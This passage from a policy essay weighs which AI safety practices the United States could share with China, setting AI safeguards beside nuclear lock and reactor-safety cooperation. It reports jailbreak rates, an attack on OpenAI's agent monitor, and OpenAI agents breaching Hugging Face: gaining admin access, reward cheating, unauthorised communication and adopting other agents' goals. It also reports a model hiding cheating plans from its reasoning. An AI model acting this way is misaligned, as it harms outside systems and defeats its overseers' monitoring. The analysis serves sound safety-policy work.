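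A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

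If Anthropic won't show this evidence to a parliamentary committee in an allied country, it is very unlikely to show it to Beijing. Rivals could realistically share only the conclusion, and even that has a drawback, because a developer that learns of a large speed-up from AI knows that its own attempts to achieve one are worth more money and staff.

The argument for secrecy applies much less to results about danger. Suppose the missing pages had shown that a model could deceive its monitors. Other developers could use that information mainly to check their own models, and it would do little to speed up their work. So a government that wants to share test results should separate evidence of harm from evidence of productivity, and should not let a company redact evidence of harm for reasons that suit evidence of productivity.

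### Safeguards

Content filters and limits on what an agent may do sit outside the model, so engineers can discuss them without explaining how they built the model. Knight and Singer would discuss these safeguards with China and exclude any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings.

This could make China's models much safer. Knight and Singer cite American government research on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but the safeguards on DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro also weakened badly when Concordia AI's testers adapted their attacks.

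Publishing a filter's design may help attackers, and how much it helps depends on the level of detail. Engineers can safely publish an encryption method because its security depends on a key that each user keeps secret. A filter has no such key, and it works only as long as attackers don't know which dangerous requests it misses.

Explaining how to build a safety filter reveals less about which harmful requests it misses than sharing a working copy does. In early 2025 Anthropic described a system in which developers list allowed and forbidden subjects, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train filters on the examples. In a test with 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A Chinese developer could follow this description with its own list and examples. Its filters would probably miss different requests than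 Anthropic's do, so studying one set would be of limited help in attacking the other.

The Chinese developer could also put political subjects on its list of blocked subjects. The method that keeps a model from explaining how to make a poison can keep it from discussing Tiananmen Square, and the United States couldn't share the method for one use without enabling the other. But Chinese companies already censor their models, so the additional harm is probably small compared with the protection against weapons.

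Filters also block people they should help, as Hugging Face discovered in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, which the models' guardrails blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI (Shen, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026), and ran it on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

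Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described this incident to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he argues that open models keep companies safer. An open model clearly did help the company analyse this attack, and using it kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's own systems. But a model that will analyse an attack for a defender may also help someone plan one. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

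A filter should take account of who is asking. If an American agent attacked a Chinese hospital, a model might otherwise refuse to help the hospital's security team. Developers could vet security teams at hospitals and companies in advance and give them a less restricted version of the model. The two countries could compare ways of doing this without discussing how their filters work, and each would decide for itself whom to approve.

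Filters do little for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration. Research on this problem may be the most valuable safeguard research for the United States to share, because most leading Chinese models are open, and a safeguard that survived tampering would protect Americans from people who misuse those models.

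Companies will share some working tools with China anyway. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance after the July attack to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Chinese defenders can download whatever the alliance publishes. Open release is sensible for tools designed to be public, but not for the filter that protects a company's own best model.

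Reports of a safeguard's weaknesses need careful timing. In October 2026 METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A Chinese developer with a similar monitor would benefit from the details, but OpenAI would be unwise to share them before fixing its own monitor.

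### Alignment training and interpretability

Alignment training shapes a model's goals. Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to explain its behavior. Both could help a rival build AI that does not deceive its operators or escape their control, which is a large part of core safety.

They are also the hardest practices to share without strengthening the rival. A model that follows its developer's intentions more closely is a better product, and is also more useful to a censor or an army. Interpretability has less direct commercial use, but it has also helped engineers build models. In 2022, researchers developing a faster alternative to the usual language model design tested their ideas on small tasks taken from interpretability work on how models repeat patterns in text.

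Knight and Singer's ban on anything that requires access to a model's inner workings would seem to exclude most work on alignment and control. MacCarthy and Schonander include both among the subjects for exchange, describing control techniques as those that keep a model within a safe environment even if it is not well behaved. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess either field, but they say a state could share a technique that stops AI from copying and improving itself without approval, if doing so lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive.

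Companies already publish a good deal of this research, which weakens the case for the ban. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and sometimes wrote that it intended to cheat on a programming task. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and often still cheated. A Chinese developer can read this and avoid destroying a useful warning signal in its own models. The finding would do little to make those models more capable.

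OpenAI also published its analysis of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. It identified four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex forms of cheating had become more common during one training run. Developers elsewhere who train agents in similar ways have good reason to look for the same trend.

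These publications don't prove that governments should share all such work. A company may publish to attract researchers or repair its reputation, and it doesn't bear the harm to its country from helping a rival. But the publications do suggest that it is better to decide by whether the work describes an alignment failure or a training recipe than by whether it examines the model's internals. Findings about how alignment fails are usually worth sharing, since a rival can check for the same fault and gains little else. Following a training recipe usually makes a model more useful as well as safer, so a government should share one only when the safety gain is much larger than the gain in usefulness, and it should not share the training data or code.

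### Protection of model weights

Developers protect model weights by limiting who can access them, recording every copy, encrypting them, and keeping the computers that store them off the internet. If a rival does this well, criminals are less likely to steal a dangerous model and remove its safeguards, but spies from the state that shared the practices are also less likely to get in. For example, an American intelligence agency that wants to inspect unreleased Chinese models would prefer that Chinese companies guard them badly.

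Bucknall and colleagues think each developer's specific security measures must stay confidential. They suggest countries could still develop common technical frameworks, such as cryptographic protocols for model weights and standard connections for secure hardware. Countries have already agreed on international standards for cryptography while keeping their own implementations secret.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale in 2024 that could help rivals decide which security practices to share. It ranks a developer's security by the attackers it can probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 stops the most determined operations of the most capable states. Rivals could exchange advice on reaching the first three levels and keep the rest to themselves.

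Advice on stopping criminal gangs would also help the rival a little against spies, because the same measures make a spy's work harder. But much of this advice is already public, so a government would preserve little advantage by refusing to discuss it. Reports on the gaps in a particular laboratory's defences would be riskier to share, because they would directly help a thief, and the rival is one of the thieves that the laboratory worries about.

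Governments also have reason to want better security in each other's laboratories because a model may attack the systems around it. In OpenAI's July incident, the company's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights generally. An American official who worries about a Chinese model escaping its operators should therefore value Chinese laboratory security more than an official who thinks only about theft.

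Protecting a model's weights from theft serves no purpose once its developer has published them, as Chinese companies have done with many of their most advanced models. Companies still have to protect the weights of open models until release, and those of closed models such as ERNIE 5.0 permanently.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes what happened, who was affected and what they should do. The attack on Hugging Face led to several such reports, and their sequence is a useful guide to what rival states could send each other.

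Hugging Face published the first report on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It disclosed that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. It connected this activity to the breach the next day, notified Hugging Face, and publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

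On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report was fairly frank. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that its agents had also reached other companies' systems.

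Each of these reports would have been useful to a rival government at a different time. An early warning lets defenders search their own networks, even if it doesn't identify the cause or the culprit. A later analysis lets developers check their models for the same faults. A shared form for AI incidents should therefore let a victim leave the cause and culprit blank at first and fill them in later. If governments waited for a full explanation, the warning could arrive weeks late.

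Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. Countries would then have to agree which types and sizes of incident to report, and who receives what information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for fast, shared incident reporting in a speech to the Security Council, according to Roytburg.

Most of the danger lies in the technical details of an attack, because anyone who has them may be able to repeat it on unpatched systems. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, and governments could follow the same order. They would need an exception for a rival that is already under attack, since it may need some of those details immediately to defend itself.

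The Hugging Face case was relatively easy to disclose, because the victim had gone public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. A government has much less reason to report an accident that only its own scientists have seen, especially if the report would embarrass it or reveal a secret model. Sharing would still be worthwhile if the same accident could happen in the rival's laboratories, but the public reports of 2026 are weak evidence that states would share such accidents.

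### The six practices compared

The verdicts in the table are judgements about the United States and China as of December 2026. An artefact here means something the recipient could use directly: a full risk report, test questions, a working filter, training data and code, security software, or the logs of an attack. Two of these stay withheld: training data and code, which would pass on most of the capability that comes with alignment, and a laboratory's security software, which would help the rival break in. The results of security audits also stay withheld because they would help the rival break in.

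| Practice | Rule | Method | Result | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and frameworks | Shareable | Shareable | Conditional: released models only, because news of unreleased ones reveals the sharer's lead | Conditional: redacted risk reports only, because full ones describe internal research |
| Evaluations | Shareable | Conditional: study design only, because tactics for drawing out abilities can strengthen the rival's models | Conditional: no evidence that would speed up AI research | Conditional: public software flaws only, because biology questions show which steps are hard |
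| Safeguards | Shareable | Conditional: general designs for external filters only, because details help attackers find gaps | Conditional: after repair, because others could exploit the weakness | Conditional: tools designed to be public, because attackers can practise on a copy of a filter in use |
| Alignment and interpretability | Shareable | Conditional: only if the safety gain is much larger, because most methods also improve the product | Conditional: failures only, because evidence of what works can guide capability research | Withheld |
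| Protection of weights | Shareable | Conditional: defences against criminals only, because the sharer relies on the others to keep the rival out | Withheld | Withheld |
| Incident reports | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Conditional: only what a victim needs for its own defence, because the rest could help someone repeat the attack |

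## The nuclear weapon lock the United States told its rival about

Governments faced the problem of sharing safety technology with an enemy long before AI. Advocates of AI cooperation usually cite the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about its new locks, hoping the Soviets would build some too. But it shared less than many accounts suggest, and it later refused similar help to China and Pakistan.

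### How the lock works

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe, some of them loaded on aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit. American inspectors at a German base found that the only American control over one such aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

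A permissive action link makes the bomb useless without a code, which the crew doesn't have until a higher command sends it. The earliest were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Engineers then developed an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered with a portable device plugged into the weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units, as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records.

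Engineers attached the early locks to the weapon's electrical circuits, so a skilled thief could wire around them. Later designers buried the lock deep inside the warhead and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass. An engineer can explain an early lock without saying much about the warhead, but to explain why a later one resists a bypass, they have to describe how parts of the warhead fit together.

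### What Washington told Moscow

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, and a president with minutes to respond could not have told them apart. A lock would make such a launch less likely without adding to the power, range or accuracy of Soviet weapons. News of the American locks might also reassure Moscow that a West German pilot couldn't start a nuclear war on his own.

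The best-documented disclosure was a public speech that John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in December 1962. He described American precautions against unauthorised use, including the new locks. According to later accounts, American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at informal meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides since 1957.

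The United States shared the idea of the lock and a general description, and left Soviet engineers to work out the rest. There is no public evidence that it gave Moscow a working lock or a blueprint, though modern summaries often suggest a transfer of hardware. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that it shared technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes the sharing of a concept in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when states help rivals protect their nuclear weapons. Ding's version fits the evidence better, since a public speech couldn't include classified drawings.

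The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons, but it's hard to tell how much the American hint influenced that decision. The Soviets already kept many warheads apart from their missiles, and their leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons. In the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, each government promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against unauthorised use, as it saw fit. The agreement specified the outcome and didn't require either side to explain its methods.

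Knowing about a safety device doesn't guarantee that a state will use it, either. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey were in conflict over Cyprus, the American defence secretary learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in Europe still had no coded lock, twelve years after Kennedy's order.

### China's requests

Agnew, who had worried about the German pilot, later carried a Chinese request to Washington. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts how Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in the early 1980s, after stepping down as director of Los Alamos. Chinese specialists there asked for help with permissive action links. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

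The treaty looks like a weak reason. It forbids members to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded one in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids members to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock with Chinese codes would only have helped China control weapons it already had. The US Atomic Energy Act was probably the greater obstacle, because it restricts sharing weapon design information with foreign countries.

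Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took up the subject again in 1994, after Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in working on safety and security. He and his colleagues concluded in a paper for the Department of Energy that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental explosion at a single point could set off a significant nuclear yield. They also guessed that Russia might already have helped China with coded locks. If so, the American refusal had not kept the locks from China, and the United States had lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

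Hecker recommended including weapons safety in a new exchange between American and Chinese laboratories. The State Department limited the exchange to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. He does not mention concern that safer weapons would be easier for China to deploy, although officials could have made that argument because China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

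Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine different technologies into a complete system for protecting nuclear material. In 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. An intelligence panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety.

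The exchange collapsed anyway when China cut off contact with the American laboratories. Hecker tried to revive the programme a few years later, but a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker is an advocate of these exchanges as well as a witness, but his account of the deadlock is specific. It shows how a spying scandal can end safety work even when nobody has shown that the work leaked anything.

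Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institute did recover. It helped China protect radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic sites and led to a joint training centre, which opened outside Beijing in 2016. But according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed government engagement. As a result, when experts from the two countries met at the centre again in July 2026, it was only for an unofficial dialogue.

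### Pakistan after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and debated whether to offer Pakistan coded locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had decided against it for legal reasons. The treaty was a much bigger obstacle with Pakistan than with China, because Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 and so counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

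Some officials also worried that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The newspaper said that the same worry had kept the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock could contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. That suspicion would not have applied if Pakistan had taken only the idea and built the lock itself.

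RAND describes another American fear, that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk. Pakistan reportedly stored its weapons in pieces at the time, so a terrorist who broke into one store would have found only part of a bomb. If locks had made Pakistani generals confident enough to keep complete weapons near the front, each weapon would have been harder to misuse but easier to steal or to fire in a crisis.

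American history supports this fear. The American armed forces resisted the locks for a long time. They eventually accepted them partly because the locks let them spread the weapons out in a crisis, so that an enemy couldn't easily destroy them all, while keeping control over their use.

The United States settled for helping Pakistan with the physical security around its weapons. By 2007 it had spent almost $100 million on this help, which included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks designed in Pakistan.

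A more modest form of sharing continues through workshops on fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to their use. NTI has taken part in these workshops with experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The participants can discuss how the United States ran its reviews without learning what weaknesses the reviewers found.

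### Deep cooperation with Russia

The United States shared far more with Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Russia had inherited a huge nuclear complex and could barely pay the people who guarded it. Congress funded help through the Nunn-Lugar programme, and the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. Their scientists then worked together directly to install fences, detectors and alarms, and to introduce ways to measure and record nuclear material so that managers would notice if any went missing.

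By around 2010, the work had improved security at roughly 200 buildings with weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union and at dozens of warhead sites. Under a separate 1994 agreement, experts from the two countries also discussed how to protect warheads from accidents and theft. These discussions dealt much more directly with the weapons than anything in McNaughton's speech did, but they stayed unclassified.

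It helped that the two sides were equals. Hecker notes that the Soviet Union ran 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China ran 45, and says that China would clearly have had more to learn from joint work. A Russian weapons designer had less to gain than a Chinese one from an American colleague's passing remark.

The cooperation ended for political reasons. Russian officials had grown tired of being treated as aid recipients, and relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That December, Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help with security at most of its sites. The equipment stayed, but American specialists could no longer check whether anyone was maintaining it.

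### Why the early lock was easier to share

Ding argues that how a state can share a safety technology depends on how complex the technology is. If it is simple, the state can pass on the basic idea and let its rival build its own version. Sharing a complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. Experts from both sides have to discuss details, try things out and correct each other's mistakes. In doing so, the giver may reveal how its own weapons work, and the recipient may have to disclose details of its weapons to get useful advice. Each side will take that risk only if the experts have built up some trust.

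By this account, the United States could tell the Soviet Union about the early lock without a close relationship because that lock was simple. Telling another country about the complex locks of the 1990s required such a relationship, which the United States had with Russian weapons scientists but not with Chinese or Pakistani ones.

RAND puts more weight on earlier contact, saying that a history of engagement was important to success in the Soviet case and that a lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. The table compares the cases on earlier contact and on the treaty.

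| Case | Help at issue | Earlier contact between weapons experts | Treaty obstacle | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | A simple lock | Very little | None; the treaty dates from 1968 | An idea and a general description |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Locks and safer warheads | Little at first; over a decade of visits by 1994 | Cited, but doubtful | Ways to protect nuclear material |
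| Pakistan, after 2001 | Locks for its warheads | Very little | Serious | Equipment and training for guards |
| Russia, 1992 to 2014 | Security of material and warheads | Growing since the late 1980s | Small | Equipment, methods and joint work |

RAND's claim about the Soviet Union does not fit 1962 well. According to Ding, the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had little contact before 1986. Academic scientists did meet at Pugwash, which may have helped spread the idea, but the speech in Michigan did not require knowing any Soviet weapons engineers. Contact mattered much more for the warhead exchange of the 1990s.

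Neither explanation fits China well. American and Chinese weapons scientists had visited each other for years before 1994, and a Los Alamos group had toured Lop Nur in 1990, yet the exchange stayed narrow. Contact may be necessary for sharing complex technology, but it isn't enough when politicians on one side believe the other is stealing secrets.

Four cases also can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of other changes. Between 1962 and 2001 the locks became more complex, but the treaty also came into force and the general idea became public. By the time China asked for help, Washington had nothing simple left to share that was still secret. Ding's theory is still useful because it explains why a state might share one version of a device and refuse to share another, which the treaty alone does not explain.

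Tacit knowledge also lasts longer than facts. Hecker thinks China's weapons scientists wanted to know how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular weapon secrets, which soon go out of date. They later rebuilt their weapons complex along similar lines, with its own graduate school. He still believes the cooperation was right, because it improved the security of Chinese nuclear material and gave Americans a rare view of the Chinese programme. An official who doubts the benefits were worth it could cite the same history.

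### Whether an AI safeguard is like the lock

The analogy with AI depends on several features of the lock that not every AI safeguard has. The most obvious is that engineers could describe the early lock without revealing the warhead's design. Some AI safeguards can also be described without revealing how the model works. A developer can require two employees to approve any copy of a model's weights, or make an agent ask a human before it deletes files. A Chinese engineer who hears about these measures learns almost nothing about the American model. The general design of an external filter reveals only slightly more.

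Alignment training is more like the later locks inside the warhead, because explaining exactly how to do it reveals part of how to build the model. A developer can still report how the training fails, just as an engineer could, without explaining how the bomb works, warn that thieves can wire around a lock.

A description of the lock was also little help to a thief without the code. The same is true of encryption for model weights, but mostly not of filters, which have no secret key.

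Once Soviet leaders knew about the lock, they had good reason to install one, because it gave them more control over their own officers and took away almost none of their firepower. An AI filter uses its developer's computing power and sometimes refuses legitimate customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never use the product. Merely telling a rival about a filter may therefore achieve less than McNaughton's speech could. Requiring human approval for an AI agent's dangerous actions is more like the lock, since a government that deploys the agent wants to stay in charge of it.

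The lock didn't make a bomb more powerful, but it could make commanders more willing to deploy it. RAND makes the same point about AI, comparing safety measures to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go "faster and more dangerously". This objection, that a safer model may be used more, again applies mainly to techniques that make a model reliable enough for the military.

Chinese developers could certainly build many safeguards from a description, just as Soviet engineers could build a lock from one. Good evaluations are harder to share this way, because much of the skill of running an uplift study is tacit. Sharing more than general advice on evaluations would therefore be more like the Russian warhead exchange than the Michigan speech, and would need the same trust between experts.

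RAND proposes starting with subjects that require little technical detail, such as risk management, thresholds and how to run a safety institute. American officials could also learn from China's experience with incident reporting. RAND found some form of it in all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025. RAND argues that meetings on these subjects would build relationships that might be needed later. The Russian case gives this argument some support, though the 1962 case doesn't prove it.

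RAND is less willing to share technical insights, even ones that Chinese researchers would probably discover themselves. It argues that a lead of only a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, which strengthens RAND's argument. But the argument applies to insights that improve capability, and hardly at all to a two-person rule.

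The analogy is weakest for open-weight models. A government normally keeps its nuclear weapons under guard, but anyone can download an open model and run it without its external filter, which takes even less skill than wiring around an early lock. Weapons designers solved this problem by building the lock into the warhead. AI researchers would probably have to build a similar safeguard into the model's weights, and explaining how to do that could reveal a lot about how to train the model. This safeguard would do the most to protect Americans from misuse of Chinese open models, but for these reasons it is one of the least like the lock that Washington described in 1962.

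## How reactor safety standards became common to rivals

Civil nuclear power is probably the best example of rival states going well beyond a minimum agreement on safety. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union told each other little about what went wrong in their reactors. By the mid-1990s Washington and Moscow had promised to warn other countries of accidents, their power companies belonged to the same safety association, and a treaty on regulating reactors was coming into force.

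### Before Chernobyl

Before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, countries exchanged some safety information, but mostly with friendly countries. GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a Western reporting system and a set of bilateral agreements. Together these let the United States and its partners share experience from about 80 percent of the world's reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, had been working on a wider system since 1983.

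The Soviet Union had agreed to join the IAEA system, but the United States hesitated. American officials wanted to be sure that the Eastern bloc would report fully. They also thought it unfair to give Moscow the results of costly safety analysis and get nothing back.

Reports of minor events are valuable because such events are far more common than accidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the operators of Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design in Pennsylvania. In 1979 the same failure and the same mistake melted part of the core there.

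In 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident, but most would not negotiate a binding agreement on such help. The agency could only publish voluntary advice, including its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which covered radioactive releases that cross a border.

### The duty to warn

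The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, scattered radioactive material over 60,000 square miles, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2014). Moscow did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted a treaty on early warning. They moved quickly partly because they could start from the 1985 guidelines. The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport. It applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country.

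The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows from a list of eight items, including the facility involved, the size and composition of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring and the steps taken to protect people nearby. It must also send updates and answer questions as far as it reasonably can.

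Almost everything on the list helps a neighbour work out where the radioactivity is going. The state must explain the cause only as far as it affects the release, and it can provide information in confidence. A Swedish official can therefore decide whether to keep children indoors without learning how the Soviet reactor works. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available.

The treaty has large gaps. It doesn't define "forthwith" in hours or set the level of radiation that triggers the duty to notify, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether and when to report it. States can opt out of the treaty's procedures for settling disputes. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China, have said they would report one.

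In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the treaty didn't apply. As a result, other countries had no explanation of an accident they might have learned from.

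### How operators review each other

The companies that run reactors went further than their governments. In May 1989, operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), as The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

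Its model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after Three Mile Island. The institute's experts inspect plants and report confidentially to the owners, whose chief executives have to answer to one another. According to slides by Wallace at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, some members challenged the institute in its first five years, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Pressure from the institute can lead to a plant shutdown, and its ratings affect companies' insurance costs.

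WANO has less power over its members but uses a similar method. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described how a review works in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, performance figures and analyses of past events. A team leader and up to 25 experienced people, some from abroad, then spend at least ten working days at the plant. They observe and interview staff, and compare what they see with a written description of an ideal plant.

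The reviewers pool their findings almost every evening, and at the end of the review they present the main weaknesses to the company's chief executive. A smaller team usually returns two years later to see what has changed. Only the plant's owner and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Kovynev explains that workers speak more freely when they trust the reviewers to keep what they hear confidential.

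WANO's reviews began as voluntary, but it later required members to accept them. By 2014 it had completed more than 500 reviews, covering nearly every operating nuclear plant. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 it was also collecting quarterly data from more than 400 reactors. The data cover about 60 indicators, including whether a plant is falling behind on maintenance. WANO still has a regional centre in Moscow and plans to open one in Shanghai.

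### From voluntary standards to national law

The IAEA's safety standards, which range from broad principles to detailed guides, bind a country only if it has written them into its own law. Enforcement still varies widely between countries (Zhou, Luo and Lee, *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (2026)). But voluntary standards can become law in many countries at once. In 2009 the European Union based a nuclear safety directive partly on IAEA documents, and its members had to put the directive into national law by June 2011 (GAO, *Nuclear Safety* (2010)).

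States also negotiated a binding treaty, but most of those with reactors wanted general principles and no international enforcement. The resulting *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994; text published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies) took effect in October 1996. Each party must have a regulator with enough money, staff and legal authority, and must keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Operators must report significant incidents to the regulator and share important lessons with operators elsewhere. The convention has no sanctions for parties that don't comply.

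The convention relies mainly on peer review by states. About every three years, each party writes a report on how it has met its obligations. Other governments send written questions and then discuss the report with that party in a closed meeting. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent.

The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows wide but uneven participation. Of 98 parties, 87 attended the meeting in April 2026. Thirteen sent no report and another 11, including China, sent theirs late. Governments asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79, although 33 parties asked none. Most of the countries that sent no report have no nuclear plants, so the missing reports are less of a problem than they might seem.

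Russia and Ukraine both took part in the 10th Review Meeting, more than four years after Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said that Russia's presence at the plant kept Ukraine from regulating it properly. A technical forum can evidently keep meeting during a war between its members, but this one couldn't return the plant to Ukrainian control.

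### Whether the reviews worked

It is hard to show how much safer any of this made reactors. The best survey evidence comes from GAO, which sent questions to 64 parties to the 1994 convention and received 32 completed replies, from parties that together ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Nearly all respondents said the convention had helped strengthen safety, but these governments were judging a system they took part in. Half of them also thought the lack of performance measures limited the convention's usefulness.

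The IAEA has better figures for its own reviews of individual plants. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of the issues by the time a review team returned, usually 18 months later. This shows that operators act on the advice, but not whether they have fewer accidents as a result. The agency told GAO in 2014 that it did not systematically track whether countries followed the recommendations from its wider range of reviews.

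WANO's confidentiality helps reviewers get honest answers, but it also makes independent research even harder. Zhou and colleagues could not trace results back to particular reviews because so few reports are public.

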